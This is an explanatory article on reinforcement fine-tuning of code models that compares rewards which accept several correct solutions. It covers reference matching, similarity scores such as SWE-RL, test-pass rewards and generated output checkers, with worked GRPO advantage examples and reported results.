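# Rewards that accept several correct solutions in the reinforcement fine-tuning of code models

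## How a code model is trained on rewards, and why one reference answer misleads it

Reinforcement fine-tuning is further training for a language model that can already do a task some of the time. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a grading program or a second model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the first model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For a code model, the prompts are programming tasks, such as writing a function or fixing a bug, and the answers are programs or patches. OpenAI's guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* contrasts the method with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on fixed correct answers.

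The *policy* is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to every possible program for a given task. A *rollout* is one complete attempt sampled from the policy. It may be twenty lines of text for a short function, but for an agent working in a code repository it includes every command and file edit up to the final patch. The *grader* computes a score called the *reward*, which is often 1 for success and 0 for failure. OpenAI's *Graders* lists string comparisons, text-similarity measures, custom Python functions and second language models as the four basic kinds of grader. Many tasks also come with a *reference solution*, a known correct program that the grader can use for comparison.

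OpenAI's guide recommends the method for tasks on which experts, working independently, would converge on the same answer. Programming only partly fits this advice, because two competent programmers will usually agree on what a function should return but will rarely write it the same way. *Deduplicating and Ranking Solution Programs for Suggesting Reference Solutions* (2023) reports an average of 3,420 publicly available correct solutions, including near-duplicates, for each introductory problem it studied on AOJ, a website that automatically judges submitted programs.

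### From rewards to updates

A reward of 1 carries little information by itself, since on an easy task nearly every rollout earns it. The training algorithm needs a baseline. An older algorithm, PPO, gets one by training an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that network and compares each rollout with other rollouts on the same task. The policy writes a group of G rollouts, the grader returns rewards r₁ to r_G, and rollout i receives the *advantage*

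Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where m is the group's mean reward and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, that is, the square root of the average squared distance from m. Every token in a rollout shares that rollout's advantage. A positive value pushes the probability of those tokens up, and a negative value pushes it down. Group sizes vary: *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per question, and Fetanat (2026), in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, used eight for both mathematics and code.

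Two more terms in the GRPO objective restrain the update. Clipping uses the ratio of each token's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. Once this ratio leaves a narrow band around 1 in the direction the advantage favors, the token stops contributing to the update, which limits how far a single batch can move the policy. The KL penalty penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting model. *AgentMath* (2025) omits the KL penalty and raises the upper clipping limit to encourage exploration. Neither term changes the sign of an advantage, which depends only on the grader.

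Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the reference solution loops over the list and keeps the biggest value seen so far. The policy writes eight programs. Three are correct: a loop that matches the reference, a call to Python's built-in max function, and a program that sorts the list and returns the last element. The other five are wrong.

A grader that compares text with the reference gives the loop a reward of 1 and the other seven programs 0. The mean reward is then 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The loop's advantage is (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or roughly +2.65, and each of the others has an advantage of −0.38. If the grader instead accepts all three correct programs, the mean rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.48.

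| Program | Advantage when only the reference counts | Advantage when every correct program counts |
|---|---|---|
| Loop, matches the reference | +2.65 | +1.29 |
| Call to max | −0.38 | +1.29 |
| Sort, return last element | −0.38 | +1.29 |
| Each of the five wrong programs | −0.38 | −0.77 |

Reference matching therefore gives the call to `max` the same reward as a program that returns the wrong number, and training makes both less likely.

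Because the reference is correct, a policy that converges on it will write correct code for that task, but what it learns causes problems on other tasks. The prompt doesn't determine whether the dataset's author wrote a loop or called max, so the policy earns credit for guessing the author's habits and loses it for programs that meet every requirement.

Reference matching also weakens the training signal. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with rewards of 0 and 1, and ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, the GRPO update for a task equals the standard deviation s times the difference between the average direction that favors the accepted rollouts and the average direction that favors the rejected ones. In the example, reference matching gives an s of 0.33 and contrasts one correct program with seven others, two of which are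 also correct. Accepting all three correct programs raises s to 0.48 and contrasts them with the five incorrect ones.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to improving the policy. A *gradient-carrying group* has rewards that are not all equal, so GRPO can learn from it. Bay and Yearick call the other groups silent. If each rollout earns the reward with probability p, a group of G rollouts is silent with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. Using the solve rates of about 215,000 problems in the Big-Math dataset, they estimate that 44% of groups of eight are silent.

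A narrow grader lowers p, the chance that a program is rewarded. On hard tasks, this produces more silent groups, in which every program gets the same reward. If a policy writes a correct program three times in eight but the reference version only once in eight, Bay and Yearick's formula gives about 34% silent groups of eight under reference matching, against about 2% when every correct program counts. Nearly all of the silent groups under reference matching would contain a correct program. *TinyV* (2025) examines the same problem in mathematics, where graders reject correct answers and so make informative groups appear to contain none.

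Current practice with large code models departs from the original formula in two ways. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, describe training at Xiaomi on models of 310 billion and 1.02 trillion parameters. They sample 16 rollouts per task, reward a patch for passing the tests, and keep only groups that contain both passes and failures. They also subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In the eight-program example, skipping that division would change the advantages from +2.65 and −0.38 to +0.875 and −0.125. The correct program that calls max would still get a negative advantage if the grader rejected it.

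### Program aliasing

The problem predates GRPO. *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis* (Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues, 2018) named it *program aliasing*. Many different programs may satisfy one specification, and training that maximizes the probability of a single reference penalizes the rest. The paper uses Karel, a teaching language in which short programs move an agent around a grid and have it pick up or put down markers. In its example, one program repeats "put a marker, move, turn left" four times, while another repeats the same steps for as long as the agent stands on a square without a marker. Both produce the same result on the example grid, but if the dataset contains the first, supervised training assigns a high loss to the second.

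Each task in their experiment consisted of six pairs of grids, showing the world before and after the program ran. The model was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that predates transformers. It received five pairs and had to write a program that also worked on the sixth. Bunel and colleagues first used supervised training on the reference programs, then reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for any program that produced the right output on all six pairs. They ran this on a dataset of one million examples and on a reduced one of 10,000. The table gives the percentage of test tasks on which the model's most probable program was correct on all six pairs, and the percentage on which it was identical to the reference.

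| Training | Correct, 1M examples | Identical, 1M | Correct, 10,000 examples | Identical, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on the reference | 71.91 | 39.94 | 12.58 | 8.93 |
| Reward, random samples | 68.39 | 34.74 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward, most probable candidates | 75.72 | 8.21 | 25.28 | 17.63 |
| Same, rewarding the best of several | 76.20 | 31.25 | 23.72 | 16.31 |
| Same, with a bonus for short running time | 77.12 | 32.17 | 24.24 | 16.63 |

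On the large dataset, rewarding correct programs among the model's most probable candidates raised the share of correct programs by almost four percentage points, while the share identical to the reference fell from 39.94% to 8.21%. Judged only by agreement with the reference, the model would have seemed much worse after training. On the small dataset, the share of correct programs doubled. This doubling is consistent with the idea that a few references are a poor guide to the range of correct programs, although the experiment did not isolate that cause.

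In the other rows, however, rewarding randomly sampled programs produced a worse model than supervised training did on the large dataset and a useless one on the small dataset, even though the definition of success was the same. Bunel and colleagues point out that a pretrained model tends to sample the same program repeatedly, so the training signal covers few alternatives. Accepting every correct program therefore helps little if the model rarely writes more than one of them.

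Differing from the reference did not in itself make a program better. When Bunel and colleagues inspected the model's highest-ranked candidates, they found variations on one program, padded with pointless steps such as a left turn followed by a right turn. Two of the reward designs in the table reduced this effect, bringing the share of programs identical to the reference back above 31% and raising correctness a little further. However, when a task counted as solved if any of the top 50 candidates was correct, the supervised model solved 86.37% of tasks, more than any reward-trained model in that comparison.

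The experiment shows that agreement with a reference and correctness can move in opposite directions during training, and by a wide margin. It is only suggestive evidence about graders, because it compares imitation of a reference with a reward for correctness and has no run in which reinforcement learning rewarded a match with the reference. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra stage of training rather than from accepting more solutions. The model was also tiny by present standards and learned from randomly generated programs.

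*Neural Program Synthesis By Self-Learning* (2019) adopted the term to explain why imitation alone hurts a program-writing model in the long run. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) uses it for functionally equivalent programs with different text. The 2026 study planted known errors in programs, then searched for the altered program that produced each wrong output. With the largest search budget, the method found a candidate program for all but one output, but across budgets it recovered the exact planted program only about two-thirds of the time.

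### The accepted set and its two errors

Bunel and colleagues' two Karel programs agree on the example grid but are not equivalent. If the agent starts on a square that already holds a marker, the four-fold repetition still runs, but the conditional version does nothing. A grader that checks only the example would accept both, whichever one the task's author intended. *Data Generation for Neural Programming by Example* (2019) measured how often this happens with small sets of examples. For 15% of the sets generated by one method, a non-equivalent program no longer than the intended one also satisfied the examples. A method that chose more informative examples reduced this to 4%. Some of the confusions had simple causes. With only five example lists, for instance, the largest element may happen to be at the same position in each.

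A grader's *accepted set* on a task is the set of outputs to which it gives full reward. Ideally this would be the same as the set of correct rollouts, which *F-GRPO* (2026) writes as C(x) for a task x. A *false negative* is a correct solution that the grader rejects, such as the call to max under reference matching. OpenAI's documentation gives the simpler example of an exact string comparison that rejects "1" because the reference is "1.0". A *false positive* is a wrong solution that the grader accepts.

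*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) expresses these errors as rates. The false-negative rate is the share of correct outputs that the grader rejects, and the false-positive rate is the share of incorrect outputs that it accepts. In the eight-program example, reference matching has a false-negative rate of two in three and a false-positive rate of zero. A grader that accepted any program that ran without crashing would have no false negatives, but it would accept all five wrong programs if they ran.

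Both errors directly affect training. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives. They combine the two error rates into a single number, Youden's J. They also observe that the designer must first choose what "correct" means. That choice matters for code because two patches can pass the same tests while one, as Dong and colleagues point out, adds needless complexity or changes files outside the request.

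A *multi-ground-truth reward* is one whose designer intends the accepted set to hold several different correct solutions. There are four main ways to build one:

- Closeness to known solutions: the grader measures how similar a program is to one or more reference solutions and gives partial credit for a near match, as in SWE-RL, a 2025 system for resolving software issues.
- Tests and checkers: the grader runs the program and accepts any text whose behavior passes.
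- Trained judges: a language model reads the program, with or without a reference beside it, and decides whether it is correct.
- Rewards for sets of solutions: the policy produces several solutions to one task, and the reward depends on how many different correct ones the set contains.

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the rewards in this field into tool-based checks, comparisons with a reference, and learned evaluators. These categories cover everything in the list except rewards for sets, which are applied on top of some other grader that determines which members of the set are correct.

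The literature has no settled name for "multi-ground-truth reward" and is scattered across several terms. Researchers in program synthesis discuss the idea under "program aliasing". *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) replaces the single ground-truth answer with a set of valid ones and calls its version "multi-answer reinforcement learning". *TinyV* treats the same difficulty as a problem of false negatives from the grader. Masud and colleagues list most rewards of this kind as "execution". In programming contests, a checker that accepts more than one valid output is called a "special judge".

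## Scoring a program by its closeness to known solutions

A similarity reward scores a program in proportion to how close it is to the reference, usually from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical text. A grader that requires an exact match gives 0 to both a nearly finished patch and nonsense.

A similarity reward doesn't run any code, which matters most for work on real software projects. To reward a patch for passing tests, a training system must set up the project with the right libraries, usually inside a Docker container (an isolated software environment), and run the tests for every rollout. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report on a family of Nvidia models, that the burden of managing containers had limited earlier work to about 10,000 distinct tasks. A similarity reward needs only a description of the problem and a patch that solved it. The patch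 can come from any merged pull request (a proposed change that a project's maintainers accepted), and the description can come from a linked issue.

The method is also faster than running tests where tests exist. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that running tests roughly doubled training time for two conventional code models, compared with checking only format or syntax. Scoring similarity to a reference took little more time than that check.

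Partial credit also helps with silent groups, in which every reward is equal. Two different patches rarely have exactly the same similarity to the reference, so nearly every group gives GRPO something to learn from. The policy learns the right thing only if the patches closer to the reference are also better.

### SWE-RL: one reference for each issue

Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) applied this idea at scale in *SWE-RL*. They collected GitHub activity from January 2015 to August 2024, copied 4.6 million repositories and assembled 24 million merged pull requests. After removing automated changes, empty changes and other noise, they had about 11 million. For reinforcement learning, they selected pull requests that changed program files and were linked to an issue describing a bug. They excluded every repository used in SWE-bench, the benchmark of real GitHub issues they planned to test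 the model on.

In early experiments, the data included only files that developers had changed, and the models learned to edit every file they saw. Wei and colleagues therefore asked a language model to name related files that needed no change, and added those to the data.

The policy, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, receives the issue and the full text of the files. It reasons about the problem and then writes its edits, which the training system converts into a patch. The reward for a rollout is

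R = −1 if the edits have the wrong format,
R = similarity(policy's patch, reference patch) otherwise.

SequenceMatcher, a standard Python tool, computes the similarity. It finds the longest stretch that two texts share, repeats the search on both sides of that stretch, and returns 2M / T, where M is the total length of the matching stretches and T is the combined length of both texts. Each of the 1,600 training steps used 32 issues, with 16 rollouts per issue.

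The trained model solved 41.0% of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. That figure depends on more than training, because the system wrote 500 patches for each issue and used generated tests to choose one. In a simpler comparison, each model received the files that needed editing and could write only one patch.

| Model | Correct format | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
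| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, before training | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Reward for an exact match with the reference | 94.2% | 29.0% |
| Reward for similarity to the reference | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the rise from 5.4% probably came from the model learning to write edits in a usable format, since supervised training produced most of that rise. The best evidence for partial credit is the gap between the last two rows, because those runs differed only in the reward. Under exact matching, the average reward was still near zero at the end of training because the policy almost never reproduced a developer's patch.

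Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward, which measures resemblance between texts, may keep the policy from exploring different patches that work equally well. This is a milder form of program aliasing, because a correct alternative now earns a low score instead of none.

### Text that looks right and code that is right

The milder form can still rank a wrong program above a correct one. Suppose a reference is 100 characters long and a policy copies it with one mistake, a minus sign where there should be a plus. The two texts match in 99 characters, so the wrong program scores 2 × 99 / 200 = 0.99. A correct program that takes another approach might score 0.3. If both appear in one group, GRPO raises the probability of the wrong program relative to the correct one.

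Wang and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by comparing meaning as well as text. They showed a 72-billion-parameter language model the policy's patch and the reference, asked it whether the two were equivalent in meaning, and used the probability it gave to "yes" as the reward. An exact match still scored 1, a patch that changed nothing scored 0, and one the system could not parse scored −1. They compared this semantic score with the lexical (purely textual) one by training the same 14-billion-parameter model on each. They also tried replacing every score below 0.5 with 0.

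The table gives results on SWE-bench Verified. "Average" is the mean solve rate over four attempts, and "any of four" is the share of issues that at least one attempt solved. For the first pair of columns, the model received the files that needed editing, and for the second, it received four files that a search step picked.

| Reward | Average, right files | Any of four | Average, searched files | Any of four |
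|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 41.7 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 54.4 |
| Lexical | 42.6 | 57.0 | 41.2 | 54.0 |
| Lexical, below 0.5 set to 0 | 42.8 | 58.0 | 41.6 | 55.2 |
| Semantic | 43.0 | 58.6 | 42.3 | 56.4 |
| Semantic, below 0.5 set to 0 | 42.9 | 57.0 | 42.1 | 56.8 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that lexical scores below 0.5 are an unreliable guide for training, while low semantic scores are still informative. The lexical cutoff helped in all four columns and the semantic cutoff in only one, but the differences are small. On 500 issues, 0.2 points is one issue, and the semantic score beats the plain lexical one by about one point on average attempts with searched files and by less with the right files. The conclusion is plausible, since two patches that share little text may be equivalent or unrelated, but this experiment supports it only weakly.

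The cutoff also doesn't recover unusual correct patches, because it gives all low-scoring patches 0 instead of ranking them against one another.

Similarity does less well in a direct comparison with tests. Ouyang and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO on 1,438 hard programming problems. Their similarity score gave 30% of the weight to shared words and 70% to shared program structure. One of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder, solved 88.4% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python functions, before this training. It solved 86.6% after training with the similarity reward and 91.5% after training with a reward based on tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, its score fell from 29.7% to 28.0% with similarity and to 29.1% with tests. When they trained on easy problems instead, similarity did about as well as tests.

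The model DiffuCoder fills in a whole program over many passes instead of writing it from left to right. Training it with a similarity reward on the hard problems raised its HumanEval score from 65.2% to 68.9% but cut its LiveCodeBench score from 13.4% to 7.1%. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the reward improved the model on problems resembling its training data but narrowed it on other problems. They recommend using similarity to supplement other rewards.

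These were small models with one random seed per run, so I would not read much into gaps of a point or two.

### Several references

With several known solutions r₁ to r_K for one task, a grader can measure the similarity s(y, r) between a program y and each of them. It must then turn K numbers into one reward, most simply by taking the mean or the maximum:

mean: R(y) = [s(y, r₁) + … + s(y, r_K)] / K
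maximum: R(y) = the largest of s(y, r₁), …, s(y, r_K)

Suppose a task has two references of equal length whose similarity to each other is 0.3. The policy writes an exact copy of each reference and a broken blend that joins the first half of one to the second half of the other. Compared with either reference, half of the blend matches exactly and the other half has a similarity of about 0.3, so the blend's overall similarity is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. The table gives each program's reward, with its GRPO advantage in brackets.

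| Program | First reference only | Mean of both | Maximum of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the first | 1.00 (+1.22) | 0.65 (0) | 1.00 (+0.71) |
| Copy of the second | 0.30 (−1.22) | 0.65 (0) | 1.00 (+0.71) |
| Broken blend | 0.65 (0) | 0.65 (0) | 0.65 (−1.41) |

When programs are scored by their closeness to a single reference solution, the broken program, which blends the two correct ones, scores higher than one of them. Averaging closeness over both references gives all three programs the same score, so the group provides no training signal. Of the three methods, only taking the maximum closeness to either reference scores both correct programs above the broken one.

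Rewarding a program by its mean similarity to the references works less well as the list of references grows. If ten references all have a similarity of 0.3 to one another, an exact copy of any of them earns (1 + 9 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.37. If the reward is instead the program's highest similarity to any reference, adding a reference can never lower the reward, but it can raise the reward of wrong programs that resemble the new reference.

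A compromise is to average over only the k nearest references, which equals the maximum when k is 1 and the mean when k is K. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) uses this rule to train a bug generator, rewarding edits that resemble a set of reference bugs. Closeness to a typical group of examples makes sense for that purpose, but a program that solves a task needs to resemble only one solution.

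BLEU, a measure from machine translation, combines references in another way. It counts the short runs of one to four words that a text shares with the references, and for each run it uses the reference that contains it most often. This suits code poorly because a program can get credit for pieces from different solutions. Nearly every short run in the broken blend appears in one reference or the other, so the blend would score close to the maximum.

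### Can a list of solutions ever be long enough?

The main objection to all these rewards is that no list of references is complete. The introductory contest problems mentioned earlier each had thousands of correct public solutions, and a policy may still write a new one. A repository issue usually comes with a single accepted patch.

Defenders of similarity scoring can reply that the list of known solutions doesn't need to include every correct program. Many solutions differ only in variable names or layout, which a structural measure can ignore, so one reference for each broad approach may cover a large share of them. A correct program that scores below 1 can also receive a positive advantage if its score is above its group's average.

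This reply answers part of the objection. Taking the maximum score over more references reduces false negatives, but the program with the wrong sign still earns 0.99 because it is so close to a correct solution. A longer list of references therefore helps most when the policy's mistakes look unlike any known solution, and least when the policy already writes plausible code with small faults.

No published experiment appears to have trained the same code model once with one reference per task and once with several, holding everything else fixed. The nearest comparison uses general instructions, mostly writing tasks. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used BLEU as the GRPO reward for a 7-billion-parameter model and varied the source of the references. They trained on 1,000 prompts and averaged the results over four benchmarks, with a language model as judge.

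| References used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Existing dataset (Tulu 3) | 45.3 |
| All five sources together | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

The run with five references scored higher than four of the five single-source runs but lower than the best one. The single-source runs average 41.3, so pooling seems to have protected the model from a badly chosen source without improving on a good one. The sources also differed in quality and length, so it is hard to isolate the effect of having more of them. For code, a fair comparison would need several correct solutions of similar quality for each task, and tests to measure the outcome.

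### References alongside tests

A reference solution can still be useful when tests determine whether a program is correct. Masud and colleagues advise basing the reward on execution whenever possible and using similarity only as an extra signal when successes are rare. They cite PPOCoder, a 2023 system that also rewards similarity in program structure and data flow.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives a program a bonus for its similarity to a reference solution. It converts both programs into abstract syntax trees, which represent the nested structure of code, and lists the types of element in each tree in order. It then compares the two lists with SequenceMatcher. The comparison ignores variable names and literal values, so renaming a variable does not affect the score, but a program that differs from the reference only in returning 0 instead of 1 also counts as structurally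 identical.

The bonus is worth up to 0.30. Passing all tests is worth 0.60, running without errors 0.25, and correct format, syntax and compilation 0.05 each. Programs that pass can earn up to 0.20 more for speed. Under these weights, a program that passes every test always scores higher than one that fails a test. The first earns at least 0.95, even if its structure has nothing in common with the reference, and the second earns at most 0.70.

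Among correct programs, though, the bonus favors those structured like the reference. If all eight rollouts pass, a reward based only on tests gives them equal scores and so provides no learning signal, whereas this reward pushes the policy toward programs that are faster and closer to the reference. Hu and colleagues' main experiments compare ways of normalizing the combined reward, so they don't show whether the structural bonus itself helps.

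Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, use the reference solution to locate mistakes. Ordinary GRPO gives every token in a failed program the same advantage, including tokens in correct lines. Their method runs the failed program and the reference solution on the first test the program fails, and records the values of their variables as they run. A second language model finds the earliest point where the two records diverge. The tokens at that point then receive the entire advantage, and later tokens receive none.

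This raised a 6.7-billion-parameter model's HumanEval score from 79.0% under ordinary GRPO to 82.1%. Its score on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, rose from 67.4% to 68.9%. Training took 18% longer. Most of the gain disappeared when Kumar and colleagues directed the advantage at random places instead, which suggests that locating the error matters.

The reference still narrows the set of accepted programs here, though less obviously. Comparing two runs makes sense only if the programs work in similar ways, so the second model first derives constraints from the reference, such as which data structures a solution may use or how fast it must be. These constraints go into the policy's prompt, and a program that violates one earns no reward even if it passes every test. When the task is to find the largest number in a list, a single-pass constraint would rule out the correct program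 that sorts the list first. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their checks may exclude correct programs with a different structure, although they say this appears rare in their setting. They suggest skipping the checks for any program that passes all the tests.

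## Accepting any program that behaves correctly

A program's correctness depends on what it does when it runs, so the most direct way to grade it is to run it. For the task of finding the largest number in a list, a test might supply [3, 9, 4] and expect 9. The loop, the call to `max` and the sorting program all return 9 and pass, and the grader doesn't need a list of known solutions. The near-copy of the reference that scored 0.99 for similarity, but has a minus sign in place of a plus, fails any test that depends on that sign.

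Before GRPO existed, researchers rewarded code models for passing unit tests (short checks that run code on a chosen input). According to Masud and colleagues, CodeRL (2022) combined graded penalties for failure with a learned critic, a second network that estimates how good a program is. PPOCoder added its similarity score because test results alone gave too sparse a signal. According to *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), RLTF (2023) used test suites as its main source of feedback. Present-day rewards can be simpler. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, a dataset of programming-contest problems from ByteDance, give +1 to a program that passes every test and −1 to any other.

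### All the tests or a fraction of them

Suppose a task has K tests, and s_k(y) is 1 if program y passes test k and 0 if it fails. Two rewards are common:

all tests: R(y) = 1 if y passes all K tests, otherwise 0
fraction passed: R(y) = [s₁(y) + … + s_K(y)] / K

The all-tests reward and the fraction reward give full reward to the same programs and differ only in how they treat programs that fail a test. A group with no correct program produces no gradient under the all-tests reward, but it usually produces one under the fraction reward because some programs fail fewer tests than others.

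In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two with everything else fixed. They trained three models on 3,521 contest and interview problems, with 16 rollouts per problem, and tested them on 403 other problems. They also trained one of the models with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group and does not divide by the spread. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

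| Model and algorithm | One attempt, all tests | One attempt, fraction | 16 attempts, all tests | 16 attempts, fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

In the first of these comparisons, the fraction reward sped up early learning, but its lead disappeared. With 16 attempts, the all-tests reward came out ahead by about two points. That is only about eight of the 403 problems, though the all-tests reward led in all four comparisons. Giving harder tests more weight did not help, and neither did switching from the fraction reward to the all-tests reward a third of the way through training.

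The fraction reward produced more varied scores, as intended. Among groups with unequal rewards, 77.5% contained at least three different values. But Li and colleagues argue that the scores steered training in unhelpful directions. In one example, the task is to compute a matrix in which each entry is the product of all the other entries in a grid, modulo 12345. A program that multiplied everything into one enormous integer and then divided passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another program took a more promising approach but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests. GRPO would therefore favor the first program, even though its approach was a dead end.

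To see how common this was, they collected 392 tasks on which no rollout in the group passed every test but DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, could provide a correct solution. A trial update with the fraction reward barely changed the probability of that solution. DeepSeek-R1 then sorted the failed programs into fixable ones, which were close to the correct solution, and unproductive ones. On 57.4% of the tasks, at least one unproductive program had a positive advantage while a fixable one had a negative advantage.

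However, this diagnosis relies on a single reference solution. The trial update tracks the probability of that solution, and the sorting counts any program with a different core algorithm as unproductive. A nearly finished program that used another valid algorithm would therefore count as evidence against the fraction reward. The final scores don't depend on one reference solution, so they are the better reason to prefer the all-tests reward.

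### One stored output is also a single reference

When a grader runs a program, the grade no longer depends on how the code is written, but the grader must still check the output. A typical contest test pairs an input with one stored output, which the grader compares with the program's output. This comparison is reliable only when the input has a single correct output.

Swift's *Code Training with GRPO*, a guide to an open-source training toolkit, uses an example problem that can have several correct answers. The program receives a set of different words made of 0s and 1s. It must reverse as few of them as possible so that the words can form a chain, in which each word starts with the last character of the previous one. The words must still all differ after the reversals. The program prints the number of reversals and the positions of the reversed words. The problem statement allows any correct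 answer.

The first case contains the words 0001, 1000, 0011 and 0111. The stored answer reverses the third word, which gives the chain 0001, 1000, 0111, 1100. Reversing the fourth word instead is also correct and gives 0001, 1000, 0011, 1110. In the last case, the program may reverse any two of four words, so there are six valid choices. The example's only test combines these two cases with two others and stores one answer, although 2 × 6 = 12 combinations are correct, even ignoring the order in which a program lists the positions.

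The toolkit's sample grader, in the version that runs code through a service called E2B, requires the program's output to equal the stored text after whitespace is removed from both ends. Eleven of the twelve combinations therefore score 0. The stored text also has a space after the 3 and an empty line that the problem statement makes optional, so a program that prints the twelfth combination without them scores 0 too. The grader rewards the fraction of tests passed, but with only one test there is no partial credit.

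This is program aliasing again, with printed outputs in place of program texts.

Such problems are common. Wang and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces, a large contest site, have several valid answers. For *ScaleBox*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 34,757 Python problems and found that 14.57% needed more than an exact comparison. About four-fifths of these allowed several outputs, and the rest required decimal numbers within a tolerance. On these problems, exact comparison rejected 59% of the known correct solutions. In a smaller, hand-checked sample from the USA Computing Olympiad, *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes custom checkers for a similar share of problems, six of 39.

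One response is to leave out problems with several correct answers. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025) did this for a benchmark of 500 Codeforces problems. They also required ten correct human solutions to each problem to print identical outputs. This makes a benchmark more reliable, but a training set built the same way would give the policy no practice on such problems.

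### How a checker works

Storing every valid output is rarely possible. One example problem in *CodeContests+* is to order n items so that certain items come before others. There are up to n! valid orders, or more than two quintillion for 20 items.

A checker replaces the list with a rule. It receives the test input, the program's output and usually the reference output, and it decides whether the program's output is valid. For the word-chain problem, a checker could work like this:

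```
for each case:
    k = number of reversals the program printed
    if k differs from the reference's number: reject
    if k is 0 or -1: go to the next case
    read k positions; reject if any is repeated or out of range
    reverse the words at those positions
    if two words are now identical: reject
    a = number of words that start with 0 and end with 1
    b = number of words that start with 1 and end with 0
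    if a and b differ by more than 1: reject
accept
```

A value of −1 means no solution exists. The last test works because words of the two mixed kinds must alternate along the chain, so their counts can differ by at most one. Words that start and end with the same character fit between them.

The only part of the reference output that this checker uses is the minimum number of reversals, because that number is the same for every correct answer. If the number is wrong in the reference, the checker will reject correct programs. *Solvita* (2026), a system for solving contest problems, avoids this risk by prompting for checkers that never read the reference answer and instead verify the output independently, by brute force if necessary. These checkers are slower, and the prompt is written on the assumption that they will run on small inputs.

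### Generating checkers and testing them

Contest sites generally keep their test cases private, so dataset builders now use language models to write tests and checkers. It is hard to know whether a generated checker is correct.

For CodeContests+, a model reads each problem and decides whether it has several valid answers. If it does, the model writes a new checker. If it doesn't, the model picks a ready-made one, such as a checker that accepts decimals within 10⁻⁶ of the reference. The system then tests the checker on the sample from the problem statement, using the sample output as both the program's output and the reference. If the checker rejects the sample output, the system returns the error to the model, which tries again.

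Testing a checker on a single correct output is a weak trial, because a checker that only compared the output's text with the reference answer would pass, and so would one that accepted everything. Wang and colleagues observe that, on problems with several answers, the model mistakenly rejects correct outputs more often than it accepts incorrect ones. A trial with a single correct output will miss most of those rejections.

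*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a harder test for checkers. A model writes 40 cases, each with an input, a plausible but possibly wrong output, the correct output and the expected verdict. It also writes three candidate checkers, and the system keeps the one whose verdicts match the expected ones most often. This test can catch checkers that accept wrong outputs as well as those that reject correct ones. However, a model also supplies the expected verdicts, so if it misreads the problem, the cases and the checkers may contain the same mistake.

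Fu and colleagues add a review stage, in which a model looks for faults in the first checker and repairs them. They tested this on 700 problems that needed a checker, and called a checker valid if it passed more than 95% of 100 generated test cases. The first stage produced valid checkers for 334 problems, and the review raised this to 426, which still left 274 without one. Most of the repairs tightened the validity checks or corrected the tolerance for rounding errors.

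Zheng and colleagues provide the most direct measurement of checkers on their own. They compared generated checkers with human-written ones on 27 difficult problems, using 269 correct and 260 incorrect programs. Depending on which model wrote them, the generated checkers accepted between 90.0% and 96.3% of the correct programs and rejected between 84.2% and 88.5% of the incorrect ones. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because they exclude checkers that had failed a preliminary trial.

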